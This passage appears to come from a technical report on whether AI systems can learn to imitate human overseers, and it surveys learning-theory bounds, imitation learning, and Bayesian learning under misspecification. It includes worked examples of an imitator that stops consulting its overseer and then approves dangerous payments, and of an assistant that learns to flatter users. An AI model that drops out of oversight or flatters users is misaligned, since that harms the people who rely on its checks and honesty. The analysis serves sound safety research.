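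Binz and Schulz also ran CORE through the experiments as a simulated participant to check whether it showed the effects the original studies had found in people. It reproduced 50 of 67. The 17 it missed include a framing effect in moral dilemmas and a context effect in which adding an inferior third product makes people favour quality over price. A few of the missed effects are fragile in the human data too. Still, a model can predict people better on average than other models do and fail to show known effects of wording and context.

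Two further findings bear on the debate safety case's proposal to have AI systems stand in for a human judge. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested language models on records from about 208,000 people. The training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant made it worse at predicting human responses, and the gap between models before and after this training was larger in newer models. Giving a model details such as a person's age, education and questionnaire answers barely helped it predict that person's responses. Developers who want to simulate a particular overseer will probably need many records of that overseer's decisions.

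None of these scores measures how well a model predicts rare, dangerous cases, because such cases barely affect an average. If a model gives a probability of only 1% to something a person is certain to do, and this happens on one choice in 10,000, its average log-loss rises by less than 0.0005. Centaur's lead over the specialised models was about 0.12, so a model with a lead that size could be badly wrong about every such emergency and still score best.

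### When a small class may be enough

The experiments above mostly used questions without a right answer, or cases that researchers chose for their difficulty. Many overseers do more routine work. When a clerk applies a written rule about payment limits, mood, taste and framing have little influence on her decisions, and a small model class that includes the rule could describe them well.

Several studies have found human decisions to be consistent or predictable in some cases. In Agranov and Ortoleva's own experiment, almost nobody gave inconsistent answers when one option was clearly better, although their review also describes another experiment in which a substantial share of people did. Ulery and colleagues found that fingerprint examiners' disagreement was concentrated on particular pairs of prints, and that examiners were highly consistent on others. According to *Using Machine Learning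 to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), several papers have found economic models with few parameters to be nearly complete on their data, which suggests that the models missed no important regularity in those data.

That last result depends on how much data the researchers had. They estimate the best achievable error with machine learning. If the algorithm has too few examples to find a pattern, that estimate will be too high, and the economic model will look more complete than it is. Similarly, Peterson and colleagues found that the standard modern version of prospect theory, a leading account of risky choice, did better than a more flexible version when data were scarce and worse when they were plentiful.

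None of these studies observed people overseeing an AI system under written rules, so the case for small classes is plausible but indirect. The case is strongest for decisions that the rules fully determine, but a company could automate those without learning from anyone. Companies keep a human overseer mainly for the remaining cases, such as a supplier's new bank account or an invoice that someone has already paid.

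## How much of a guarantee survives when the human is outside the class

A designer's class is unlikely to capture everything an overseer does, but it may come close. The guarantee's usefulness then depends on how its bound grows with the misspecification level Δ. In some theorems a Δ of 1% adds about 1% to the error rate, while in others it leaves no useful guarantee.

### Single decisions

The simplest case is a learner that makes separate decisions on requests that arrive at random. In 1992, Haussler used statistical decision theory to generalise the standard model of learning from examples. Kearns, Schapire and Sellie (1994), in *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning*, built on this work and gave agnostic learning its name. They require that, with high probability, the learner's expected loss is at most opt + ε, where opt is the lowest expected loss in a *touchstone class*. The touchstone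 class is only a standard of comparison, so the learner may search a larger class. The definition assumes nothing about the human, but the examples must be independent.

Let *d* be the VC dimension of the class. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a learner needs about *d*/ε examples if the human is in the class and, in the worst case, about *d*/ε² if not. With *d* = 10 and ε = 0.01, that is 1,000 examples compared with 100,000.

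The difference arises because, when some model is perfect, one disagreement is enough to rule out any other. When every model errs, the learner has to compare error rates. Suppose one model is wrong on 20% of requests and another on 21%. In 1,000 examples they will make about 200 and 210 errors, but chance moves each count by about 13. In 100,000 examples the gap is about 1,000 errors, and chance moves each count by only about 130.

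The penalty is smaller if the best model is nearly right. If that model errs at rate ν, the number of examples needed is about *d*(ν + ε)/ε², by a standard refinement of the bound. With the same *d* and ε, that is 3,000 examples when ν is 2% and 21,000 when ν is 20%.

Even with the extra examples, the guarantee is weaker, because the learner ends up within 1% of the best model rather than within 1% of the overseer. If the best model is wrong about duplicates, which make up 2% of requests, the bound on the learner's error is 3%. More data can bring that bound down towards 2% but never below it.

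Computation is a further obstacle. Kearns and colleagues prove that agnostic learning is at least as hard as learning from a human who is in the class but whose records an adversary sometimes falsifies. They also give strong evidence that agnostic learning is intractable even for simple conjunctions, such as "refuse if the supplier is new and there is no purchase order". If a class is easy to learn under realizability, some fast algorithm still works without that assumption, but its error can be of order *d* times opt, which is around 20% when *d* = 10 and opt is 2%. Such multipliers matter more than sample sizes in what follows, because no amount of data removes them.

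### Learners that choose their questions

Under realizability, a learner that picks its own questions can need far fewer examples than one that watches random requests. Suppose the overseer refuses every request above some limit. A learner that halves the remaining range with each question needs seven questions to locate the limit to within 1% of requests, whereas one that watches random requests needs about 300 to be 95% sure of the same precision.

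Suppose the learner first asks about a duplicate invoice for 500 dollars. The overseer refuses it, and the learner concludes that her limit is below 500 dollars when it is really 1,000. Asking about the same invoice again will not help, because she will still refuse it. The learner has to ask about many different invoices near each sum and compare how many she approves.

In the worst case, any method must ask at least on the order of (ν/ε)² questions. If ν is 20% and ε is 0.1%, that is 40,000 questions, compared with about 200,000 random examples. Choosing questions therefore reduces the number needed by a factor of about 1/ν instead of exponentially. It is still worthwhile if the designer accepts an ε no smaller than ν, the best model's own error.

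An unsure human reduces the number of queries the learner can skip, even if she is inside the class. In *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues study a learner that queries a noisy expert whose answers follow a model in a known class. Their bound on the number of queries includes every round on which the expert's first and second choices are almost equally likely. If the overseer is evenly split between two answers on 3% of requests, the learner can keep asking about that 3% forever without exceeding the bound.

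A stricter standard, "knows what it knows" learning, suits an agent that must not act on a wrong guess. The learner must either predict accurately or answer "I don't know", and it sees the human's decision only in the second case. If the human is deterministic and in the class, the version-space learner from the first section meets this standard by answering "I don't know" whenever its remaining models make different predictions. With N models, this happens at most N − 1 times, because each decision it sees eliminates at least one model.

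The agnostic version assumes that the best model's prediction is always within some distance D of the human's. Suppose the overseer gives each invoice a risk score, and one model is always within five points of her score, so D is five. The learner discards any model that misses an observed score by more than five points. If the remaining models' predictions for the next invoice span at most ten points, the learner predicts the midpoint, which is within five points of the best model's prediction and so within ten of her score. If they span more than ten, the learner asks her for the score. Her answer must be more than five points from at least one model's prediction, so the learner discards that model. The learner still asks at most N − 1 questions, but its error can be as large as 2D, twice the limit for the best model.

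This works because D applies to every invoice, not just to the average. Such a limit is useless for yes-or-no decisions, because a single unexpected refusal makes D as large as it can be. The designer can instead allow for *k* exceptions and have the learner discard a model only after *k* + 1 errors. With the three models from the first section and 20 duplicates, this learner asks at most 62 questions, but it can still wrongly pay all 20 duplicates without asking. If duplicates keep arriving at a steady rate, both numbers keep growing.

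### When one mistake leads to the next

So far a mistake on one request has had no effect on the next. When actions change later situations, errors can compound. Suppose a copy of the overseer errs with probability ε in the situations she meets, and the worst cost of a single step is 1. The chance that its first mistake comes at step *t* is at most ε. The copy may then be somewhere she never showed it, and in the worst case it pays the full cost on all the remaining steps, including this one. Over T steps the expected extra cost is at most

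ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2,

which is of order T²ε. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound of this kind, and a known example shows that losses can really grow this way. In payment terms, suppose the overseer pays from two bank accounts in turn, and the system learns to use whichever account it did not use last. If it slips on 0.1% of payments, it will make an average of 0.1 slips in 100 payments. But each slip puts every later payment on the wrong account until the next slip, so an average of 4.7 payments come from the wrong account.

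Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Train a policy on the human's demonstrations.
2. Run that policy, record the situations it gets into, and ask the human what she would do in each.
3. Add her answers to all the earlier data, train again and repeat.

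The best policy from this process has an expected cost of at most the human's plus *u*Tε_N plus a constant. Here *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the human takes over immediately afterwards. If the overseer would put the payments back on schedule at once, *u* is 1, and *u*Tε_N is 0.1 for 100 payments with an ε_N of 0.1%. If nobody can undo the mistake, *u* can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before.

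The other quantity, ε_N, is the average loss of the best policy in the class on the situations that arose during training. It measures misspecification, and further rounds of training do not remove it. A class can also do well in the situations the human encounters but badly in those the learner encounters. For example, the rule "use the other account" matches the overseer perfectly while everything is on schedule, but it gives the wrong answer right after a slip.

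DAgger therefore helps most where mistakes are easy to correct. It also requires the learner to get into bad situations so that the human can comment on them. This is acceptable in a driving game, but not with real payments unless someone holds the payments back during training.

### How training can amplify a small gap

If the human is in the class, errors need not compound at all. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate a 2024 result for a learner that picks the policy giving the highest likelihood to *n* recorded episodes. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared *Hellinger distance* between its episodes and the human's is at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/*n*. (This distance is zero for identical distributions, and its square is at most 2.)

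The bound does not depend on the number of steps in an episode. The reason is easy to see with deterministic policies, since a policy fails on an episode if it departs from the human at any step. A policy that does so in 1% of episodes will probably be ruled out within a few hundred episodes, whether they last ten steps or ten thousand. For 1,000 policies, 10,000 recorded days and 95% confidence, the bound on the squared distance is 0.002. The copy then loses at most 4.5% of the highest possible daily reward, however many requests the day contains.

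Outside the class, the best available bound has the form

squared distance of the copy ≤ C × squared distance of the best policy + sampling error.

Rohatgi and colleagues show that for ordinary likelihood training, C grows with the number of steps T, roughly as T log W, where W is an upper bound on the ratio of the human's probability of taking an action to a model's. If a model gives zero probability to an action the human takes, C can be infinite.

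An example shows how this happens. Suppose the overseer handles 200 routine requests a day and approves 90% of them at random. On one day in 1,000 a note announces an audit, and she refuses everything. The class has two policies:

| Policy | Ordinary days | Audit days | Total variation distance from her over a day | Average log-loss above hers per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Approves 90%, as she does | Ignores the note and approves 90% | 0.1% | 0.46 |
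| B | Approves 88% | Refuses everything, as she does | 35% | 0.40 |

Policy A is much closer than B to the human's overall behaviour, but likelihood training selects B because A's predictions on audit days are bad enough to outweigh B's small error on every other day. B may still suit a designer who cares about audits, since C measures closeness to the human's whole pattern of behaviour, and a safety case may depend much more on one day in 1,000.

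A larger C affects reward less than distance, because the bound on lost reward grows with the square root of C. If the best policy's squared distance is 0.0001, the bound is 1% of the maximum reward when C is 1 and about 10% when C is 100.

Rohatgi and colleagues then ask whether better training could avoid the amplification. In principle it can. A method called the ρ-estimator, which compares policies with one another over whole episodes, achieves a constant C. It is impractical for large classes, however. Any method that adds up a separate loss for each step has a C of at least order T in the worst case, even with unlimited data. (The example behind this proof has an extremely small misspecification level, of 2⁻ᵀ, so it does not show that larger gaps suffer equally.)

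For a simple family of sequence models, they also prove that no fast algorithm can reduce C to nearly a constant unless a standard cryptographic assumption is false. Their result doesn't rule out a fast algorithm that achieves a larger C, such as the square root of T. With two possible actions per step, they give an algorithm that reduces C from T to T/K for any fixed K, but the data and computing time it needs rise steeply with K. Another improvement removes the dependence on W, but it needs the expert's exact probability for each action she took, which a language model can report but a person cannot.

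*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) trained learners to copy experts that had more information than the learners had, in tasks of 50 to 450 steps. The errors of plain copying compound as tasks get longer, and the results suggest that misspecification is a more fundamental cause of this than a shortage of data.

A human's random slips can be just as damaging if the aim is to copy what she meant to do. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, learning from recordings alone then degrades by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. The paper's upper bound grows as 1/(1 − η)ᵀ, where η is the rate of slips and T is the number of steps. This expression is one over the chance that a recording contains no slips. With 5% slips, it is about 170 for 100 steps and over 100 billion for 500. Sekhari and colleagues show that a learner that can ask about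 situations as they arise avoids this exponential growth.

The learner can also need many demonstrations when episodes are short. In the construction by Zhang and colleagues from the first section, the learner makes just one decision per episode, and the expert rarely picks the good action that the learner could copy. If that action appears in one demonstration in 1,000 and the class has 1,000 policies, the learner needs on the order of 7,000 demonstrations.

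### Practising instead of copying

A learner that cannot match the expert everywhere has to find out which mistakes seriously hurt its performance, and *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* argues that this requires practice in the environment. Practice alone is not enough. The paper cites a lower bound for a learner that can ask an expert outside the class for the long-run value of any action. In the worst case, the number of questions it must ask still grows in proportion to the number of policies in the class, which can be as large as 2ᵀ. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* likewise concludes that such an expert offers no statistical advantage in general when her policy is outside the class.

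The paper therefore adds an assumption about the *policy completeness error*, ε_Π. This is the difference between the greatest improvement that any choice of actions could bring and the greatest improvement that a policy in the class could bring, starting from situations in the expert's recordings and taking the worst case over policies and reward functions. The paper's algorithm, GUITAR, has a misspecification term of Tε_Π, so losses grow only linearly with T if ε_Π stays constant. But ε_Π can be as large as T, which makes the term T² again, so a reader still has to check that the class is flexible enough for the task at hand.

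The paper also finds that a learner should practise from situations it can reach. If the overseer phones suppliers and the system cannot, training the system on what to do after a call is of little use. Records from a less skilled clerk who never phones may be more useful.

### A policy that stops when validators disagree

Goel and colleagues limit compounding errors by letting the learner stop. The learner has records of the human's situations and actions in a training environment, but only of her situations in the test environment. Suppose the company opens a branch abroad, and the log there lists the requests the overseer handled but not her decisions. The learner should rarely stop in the training environment, and in the test environment it should do almost as well as she would until it stops.

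The learner's policy is safe as long as some validator disagrees with it no later than the human would. The human's policy is unknown, so the validators must work against every candidate for it. Suppose an opponent draws a candidate at random from some distribution, and the learner draws K validators from the same distribution. All K + 1 policies are then interchangeable, so the chance that the candidate disagrees with the learner's policy before any validator does is at most 1/(K + 1). By the minimax theorem of game theory, there is a single way of drawing validators that achieves this bound against every candidate, on average over the recordings. The number of validators needed does not depend on the length of an episode or the size of the class.

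If the human is in the class, the designer can make both the stopping rate and the regret arbitrarily small by collecting more data. For example, with 1,000 deterministic policies, a million recordings from each environment and 95% confidence, the theorem gives a stopping rate of at most 0.6% and regret of at most about 5% of C_max, the highest possible total cost of an episode.

If she is outside the class, the learner can no longer insist that validators match her on every training recording, so it penalises their disagreements at a rate Λ. Recall that Δ here is the chance that the best policy departs from her at least once in an episode, in whichever environment is worse. With unlimited recordings, the theorem reduces to

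stopping rate ≤ 4(K + 1)Δ + 2/Λ,
regret ≤ C_max × ((1 + 4Λ)Δ + 2/K).

Each extra validator makes a late stop less likely but adds false alarms, because it also differs from the human. Ignoring constants, the combined total for K validators is about KΔ + 1/K. This is smallest when K is 1/√Δ, which is why both bounds are of order √Δ. If Δ is 1% and there are ten validators, false alarms and late stops each contribute about 10%.

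The constants weaken the guarantee further. With Δ at 1%, setting both K and Λ to 7 gives a bound of 61% on the stopping rate and 58% on regret as a share of C_max. To bring both bounds down to 10%, Δ would have to be about 0.03%. If a day's work is an episode of 200 independent requests, the best policy could then differ from the overseer on at most about one request in 650,000. The algorithm may do much better than these bounds, but that isn't guaranteed. The guarantee also holds only on average over the random choice of validators, whereas the realizable result holds with high probability for the validators actually drawn.

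Goel and colleagues tested a simplified version in five simulated environments. They trained each learner on 30 demonstrations, then changed the environment and let the expert take over whenever the learner stopped. The table shows how much this closed the performance gap between a plain copy of the expert and the expert itself.

| Environment | Change | Gap recovered | Episodes stopped in training environment |
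| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | 40% heavier | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber | Harder game mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | Harder game mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | Harder game mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| BipedalWalker | Motors at 40% of normal torque | 51% | 1.6% |

These are good results for so few stops, but the careful choice of validators clearly helped only in Pendulum. There, with stops limited to 5% of training episodes, the method closed 99.8% of the gap, while a random committee of the same size closed 73%. In the other environments, a random committee did about as well. It mattered more that the validators could disagree. In BipedalWalker, validators that were near-copies of the learner's policy closed only 16% of the gap, compared with 51% for validators trained to disagree with it on the test recordings.

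The method also failed in some cases. After a single shove at the start of a BipedalWalker episode, it recovered nothing, because the later situations looked like those in training. In one version of Space Invaders, handing over late was worse than never handing over. The experts were all trained programs, and the main comparisons varied the environment rather than the expert's distance from the class, Δ, so they do not show how the method performs as Δ grows.

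Recordings of the expert in the test environment are the hardest requirement to meet. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that these recordings may not exist before deployment. If the AI system itself creates a situation, no human will have been recorded in it beforehand. Their guarantee also does not limit how often the learner stops in the new environment, so a large change in the environment could make it stop in almost every episode. Handing over control assumes that a human is always ready to take over and that doing so has no downside.

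### Working out what remains

A reader can estimate what is left of a guarantee from three things:

1. *The measure of Δ.* It may count single decisions or whole episodes, and it may refer to situations the human meets or situations the learner gets into.
2. *The factor.* This is whatever the theorem multiplies Δ by, including any square root and any constants the paper gives.
3. *The harm from one error.* Most theorems set the worst cost of a step or an episode to 1, so the reader has to put the real cost back.

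Suppose the best policy disagrees with the overseer on one request in 10,000, and there are 200 requests a day. The table ignores sampling error and assumes the same rate of disagreement in every situation.

| Guarantee | Δ in the theorem's own measure | What the theorem does with it | Bound for one day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate decisions | 0.01% of requests | Multiplies by 200 | 0.02 worst-case errors |
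| Plain copying | 0.01% of requests in her situations | Multiplies by 200² | 4 worst-case errors |
| DAgger, with *u* = 3 | 0.01% of requests in the learner's situations | Multiplies by 3 × 200 | 0.06 worst-case errors, plus a constant |
| Step-by-step likelihood training | Squared distance of about 0.04 over a day | Multiplies by about 200 and takes the square root | None, since the result is above the maximum loss |
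| Selective imitation | 2% of days | Takes the square root, with constants | 82% of the worst possible day |

The rows show that the same level of disagreement can leave a useful bound in one theorem and none in another. The mentor algorithm in an earlier section is more extreme still, with a factor of 100 million over a trillion steps. The rows don't rank the theorems, though, because the theorems cover different problems. Selective imitation, for example, must handle a changed environment.

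The last step is to multiply by the largest harm a single error could cause. If a wrong decision costs at most 1,000 dollars, the bound for separate decisions is 20 dollars a day, which a company might accept. If one fraudulent payment could cost ten million dollars, the bound is 200,000 dollars a day. Using the average cost of an error instead of the worst is safe only with evidence that the disagreements don't fall mainly on the costly cases.

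The calculation can also start from the loss the company will accept. Suppose that is an expected 100 dollars a day, the worst error costs ten million dollars, and the system uses DAgger with *u* = 3. Even ignoring the constant, the best policy can then differ from the overseer on at most one request in 60 million. At 200 requests a day and 250 working days a year, she would take 1,200 years to handle that many.

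## How a Bayesian learner behaves when every model of the human is wrong

Agnostic guarantees compare a learner with the best model in its class. They don't establish which model a Bayesian learner will come to believe when all of them are wrong, or how confident it will become. Both matter for safety because several algorithms in earlier sections use the learner's uncertainty to decide when to ask for help.

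### Growing confidence in the nearest model

Suppose an overseer's decisions are independent draws from a distribution P, and the learner has two models, Q₁ and Q₂. Each decision x multiplies the odds in favour of Q₁ by Q₁(x)/Q₂(x), so the average change in the log-odds per decision is

E[log Q₁(x)/Q₂(x)] = D(P‖Q₂) − D(P‖Q₁).

As data accumulate, the posterior odds between two models grow exponentially in favour of the one with the smaller KL divergence from the truth, at a rate set by the difference between the two divergences. A learner whose models have divergences of 5 and 5.02 becomes confident in the first about as fast as one whose models have divergences of 0 and 0.02. A model can therefore reach a posterior probability close to one by being closer to the truth than its rivals, even if it is a poor model of the human.

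Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that in the general case, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up within a set Berk called the asymptotic carrier. According to *Active learning with a misspecified prior* (Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack, 2017), this set contains the models with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. The set can have more than one member, in which case the posterior may never converge.

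A simple example can be adapted from *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014). Suppose one model predicts that the overseer approves 20% of payment requests and the other predicts 80%, when she really approves half. The two models are equally far from the truth. But each approval multiplies the odds in favour of the second model by four, and each refusal divides them by four. After 1,000 decisions, the numbers of approvals and refusals will typically differ by about 30, which gives odds of about 2⁶⁰ to one. The learner will be almost certain of one model, but which one will be a matter of chance, and it may switch to the other as more data arrive.

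Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, prove that the posterior concentrates near the closest model for much larger classes. Their theorem requires enough prior weight near that model, a limit on the complexity of the class, and a finite KL divergence. The three-rule class from the first section fails the KL condition once the overseer refuses a duplicate. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, use examples to show that prior weight near the closest model is not enough by itself to guarantee concentration.

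Concentrating on the nearest model can be good enough. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a learner that assumes the wrong distribution for random errors can still estimate the average response correctly. For example, if the overseer gives each invoice a risk score, a learner can find her average score for each kind of invoice even if its model is wrong about how her scores vary around that average.

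The learner may still misjudge how precise its estimate is. *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) proves that the posterior can have the right centre but the wrong width. Suppose the model assumes that the overseer's scores have a standard deviation of one point, when it is really three. The learner's 95% interval will then contain her true average only about 49% of the time, and more data will not improve that rate.

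### An imitator that stops asking

An independent calculation shows how this confidence can affect a safety algorithm. Suppose 5% of all requests are dangerous, and the overseer refuses exactly those. The system is the conservative imitator of Cohen and colleagues, which assigns each action the lowest probability given by any model in its top set and asks the overseer with the remaining probability. Its threshold α is one in a million. The class contains two models with equal prior weight, and both ignore the content of the request. One predicts that the overseer approves 90% of requests, the other 95%.

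| | Both models in the top set | Only the 95% model left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approves without asking | 90% | 95% |
| Refuses without asking | 5% | 5% |
| Asks the overseer | 5% | 0% |
| Dangerous requests approved, per 1,000 requests | 45 | 47.5 |

The overseer approves 95% of the requests the system asks about. Each answer therefore raises the log-odds in favour of the 95% model by an average of

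0.95 × ln(0.95/0.90) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.10) ≈ 0.0167.

The 90% model leaves the top set when the odds against it reach a million to one (a log-odds of 13.8). That takes about 830 queries, give or take 280, or about 16,500 requests at a query rate of 5%.

The probabilities of approving and refusing then add up to one, so the system never queries the overseer again. It cannot recover, because only the overseer's decisions change the posterior and the system no longer receives any. From then on it approves 95% of dangerous requests, although the overseer would refuse all of them. It has already approved about 740 dangerous requests by this point, but until its last query the overseer was still answering some of its questions.

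Disagreement between models doesn't measure how far they are from the human, so a system that asks the human only when its models disagree won't ask when they agree and are all wrong. In the first section, an unexpected refusal revealed the problem by emptying the version space. That can't happen here, because both models allow for occasional random refusals. The 95% model even predicts the overseer's overall refusal rate exactly.

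Lowering α only delays the problem, because the number of queries grows with the logarithm of 1/α. The imitator stops after about 1,650 queries when α is 10⁻¹² and after about 13,800 when α is 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

The imitator can eliminate models even faster when they disagree strongly. Suppose one model predicts 20% approvals and the other 80%, while the overseer approves half of all requests at random. The imitator initially queries the overseer on 60% of requests. After an average of 100 queries, it eliminates one of the models by chance, and from then on it approves either 20% or 80% of requests without ever asking again.

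### Why the nearest model may not win

The 95% model was the best in its class, but Grünwald and van Ommen found that a Bayesian learner can also predict badly for a long time when its class contains a much better model. Their learner fitted linear regressions with up to 50 explanatory variables, and every regression assumed the same amount of noise at every point. In the simulated data, half of the points had no noise and lay exactly where the correct regression predicted.

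The class contained the correct regression function, which had substantial prior weight and was the best choice by both KL divergence and squared error. Even so, the posterior moved towards complicated models that fitted the noise, and for roughly the first 100 observations the squared error was about three times that of the best model. The learner eventually recovered, but took much longer when the class allowed 100 variables. When the noise assumption was correct, the same learner performed very well, and the extra variables did no harm.

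A Bayesian learner predicts with a weighted average of its models. Many complicated curves can agree at the noiseless points and differ everywhere else. Their average then predicts little noise at those points and a lot elsewhere, a pattern that no single model in the class can represent. The average can therefore assign high probability to the data even though the individual curves are poor. Grünwald and van Ommen call this "bad" misspecification, and their analysis suggests that it cannot happen if the class contains every mixture of its members. For ordinary regression, such a class would be impractically large.

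Their remedy is to give the data less weight:

new posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η.

A *learning rate* η of 1 gives Bayes' rule. With η at 0.5, twenty observations count as ten, and with η at zero they have no effect. The SafeBayes method tries several values of η and checks how well a single model drawn at random from the posterior would have predicted each new observation. This penalises a posterior whose models predict well only when averaged. Choosing η by the usual Bayesian criterion does not work, because that criterion scores the averaged prediction and tends to favour a value close to 1.

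In the model-averaging experiments, SafeBayes did far better than ordinary Bayes when the model was wrong and only slightly worse when it was right. Grünwald and van Ommen concede that they chose the data to cause trouble and that nobody yet knows how often similar problems arise in practice.

SafeBayes would not rescue the payments imitator, because the 95% model is already the best in the class. With η at 0.4, the imitator would need about 2,070 queries instead of 830 to eliminate the 90% model, and would then stop asking just the same. (A later section considers replacing the single prior with a set of distributions.)

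### When the learner's actions shape its data

Berk's result concerns a learner that only watches. An AI system that works with a person also affects what it sees, so which model fits best can depend on what the system does. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define an equilibrium for this situation with two conditions:

1. The agent's behaviour is optimal given its beliefs.
2. Its beliefs give all their weight to the models closest in KL divergence to the data that this behaviour produces.

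If the agent's behaviour settles down, it provably settles into an equilibrium where nothing the agent observes favours another model in its class, even though the agent may be badly wrong.

In one example, an instructor praises or criticises a student's performance and then watches the student perform again. The two performances are independent, so the feedback has no effect. But the instructor does not allow for regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good or bad result to be followed by a more ordinary one. Students tend to improve after being criticised for poor performances and get worse after being praised for good ones, so the instructor concludes that criticism works and praise does harm.

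The instructor incurs a penalty for dishonest feedback, in proportion to how far the performance was from average. If that penalty is two units of future performance per unit of distance, then in equilibrium the instructor criticises everyone who performs less than 0.88 standard deviations above average, which is 81% of students. Honest feedback would mean criticising 50%. An AI system could make the same mistake about its overseer. If it sends her a reminder after every day with unusually many errors, she will usually make fewer the next day, even if the reminders do nothing.

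The learner's behaviour may also never settle. Fudenberg and colleagues describe a seller who can set a low, middle or high price and believes one of two models of profit must be correct.

| Price | Profit if model A is right | Profit if model B is right | True average profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 1 | −3 | −1.3 |
| Middle | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| High | −3 | 1 | −1.3 |

A seller who believes model A sets the low price and earns −1.3 on average. This average is closer to model B's prediction (−3) than to model A's (1), so the seller's belief shifts towards model B. The seller then tries the high price, which produces evidence for model A.

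Charging the middle price doesn't help the seller tell the two models apart, because both predict the same profit there. An impatient seller eventually settles on that price. A sufficiently patient seller always expects more information to be worth the cost, so the seller's beliefs and prices never stop changing. In this example the patient seller does worse, losing 1.3 on average instead of 0.3. If one of the models were correct, patience would help the seller find it.

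*Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2020) shows that such a learner can settle only on a "uniform" equilibrium, where its action is optimal under every model that ties for the best fit. If the action is strictly optimal under all of them, some initial beliefs make that outcome almost certain. A designer's choice of prior may therefore determine which mistake the system ends up making.

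In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas to AI systems that flatter their users. Their assistant can either agree with a user or correct them. The assistant assumes that if users approve of agreement with probability θ, they approve of correction with probability 1 − θ. Suppose users really approve of agreement 60% of the time and of correction 80% of the time. An assistant that always agrees will estimate θ at 0.6, infer that only 40% of corrections would win approval, and keep agreeing.

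Even if the assistant corrects the user in one conversation out of ten, the best-fitting θ is 0.56, so agreeing still seems better. By the paper's formula, it would have to correct users in more than a quarter of conversations before its estimate favoured honesty. If users approved of each response less than half the time, the assistant would instead switch back and forth between agreeing and correcting, because whichever response it was using would seem worse.

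The example illustrates how a model class can trap a learner, but it is weak evidence about real language models, although the paper draws broad conclusions about them. The trap follows from the assumption that the two approval rates add up to one. An assistant that estimated the two rates separately would learn from the same occasional corrections that honesty wins more approval.

### Whether a richer class solves the problem

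Defenders of Bayesian methods can reply that these examples use unrealistically small model classes, and that a rich enough class will contain a model very close to the human. The posterior will then concentrate on that model if it has enough prior weight. Cohen and colleagues express a similar hope in their conjecture about approximate models.

How much protection a close model gives depends on the direction of the KL divergence. The table gives the highest probability a model can assign to an event over a whole run if the total divergence is 0.1.

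| Divergence that equals 0.1 | The human never causes the event | The human causes it with probability one in a billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D(human‖model) | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| D(model‖human) | 0% | 0.7% |

The posterior concentrates on the models with the smallest D(human‖model). This direction of the divergence gives weaker protection because it hardly penalises a model that gives a small probability to something the human never does. A total divergence of 0.1 is also hard to stay within, since 0.001 per decision reaches it after 100 decisions.

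Cohen and colleagues prove a bound in the safer direction for their imitator, but it applies only while the true policy is in the top set, and a policy outside the class can never be in that set.

Without the true policy, the imitator can still be safe if one model in its top set refuses every dangerous request, because it never approves anything with a higher probability than the most cautious of those models does. The question is whether such a model will stay in the top set. Suppose one request in 100,000 is dangerous. The overseer refuses all dangerous requests and a random 10% of the rest. The class has two models with equal prior weight:

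- The flat model predicts that she approves 90% of all requests, including dangerous ones.
- The danger-sensitive model correctly predicts that she refuses every dangerous request, but puts her approval rate for the rest at 89%.

For a learner that sees all her decisions, the flat model is closer to her actual behaviour. The other model's small error about routine requests lowers its log-likelihood by about 0.0005 per request, while ignoring danger lowers the flat model's by only about 0.00002. After about 27,500 decisions, the odds will typically be a million to one in favour of the flat model, and there is a 76% chance that no dangerous request will have arrived by then.

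The imitator does better because it chooses its questions. The two models nearly agree on routine requests, so it asks about only 1% of them. On dangerous requests, it asks 90% of the time and refuses the rest. Dangerous requests therefore influence what it learns far more, and the danger-sensitive model becomes the better fit. When α is one in a million, the flat model leaves the top set after about 890,000 requests on average, and the imitator never approves a dangerous request.

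This success depends on how accurately the danger-sensitive model predicts approval of routine requests. If it put the approval rate for those requests at 88% instead of 89%, the flat model would usually win after about 720,000 requests. The imitator would then approve 90% of dangerous requests and never ask about another. A richer class is more likely to contain a danger-sensitive model that is also accurate about routine requests. But it is also likely to contain more models that ignore danger and fit routine requests even better, for example by tracking the overseer's moods or her Friday afternoon habits.

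## How to test whether the human model fits

A Bayesian learner's confidence indicates which of its models is closest to the overseer, but not whether any of them is close enough. To find out, a designer has to compare their predictions with decisions by the overseer that the learner neither selected nor used to fit the models. Tests that use the company's existing records take the least work, so it makes sense to run them first.

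### Predicting decisions the model has not seen

The basic test is to fit the model to some of the overseer's decisions and see how well it predicts the rest. Since a random sample may contain no fraud, the company should build a test set from the cases that matter, such as past frauds, duplicates and changed account numbers, and score the model on each kind separately. It should also leave some kinds out of training entirely, because in Oh and Gobet's tests, models that predicted familiar experiments almost equally well differed widely on new ones.

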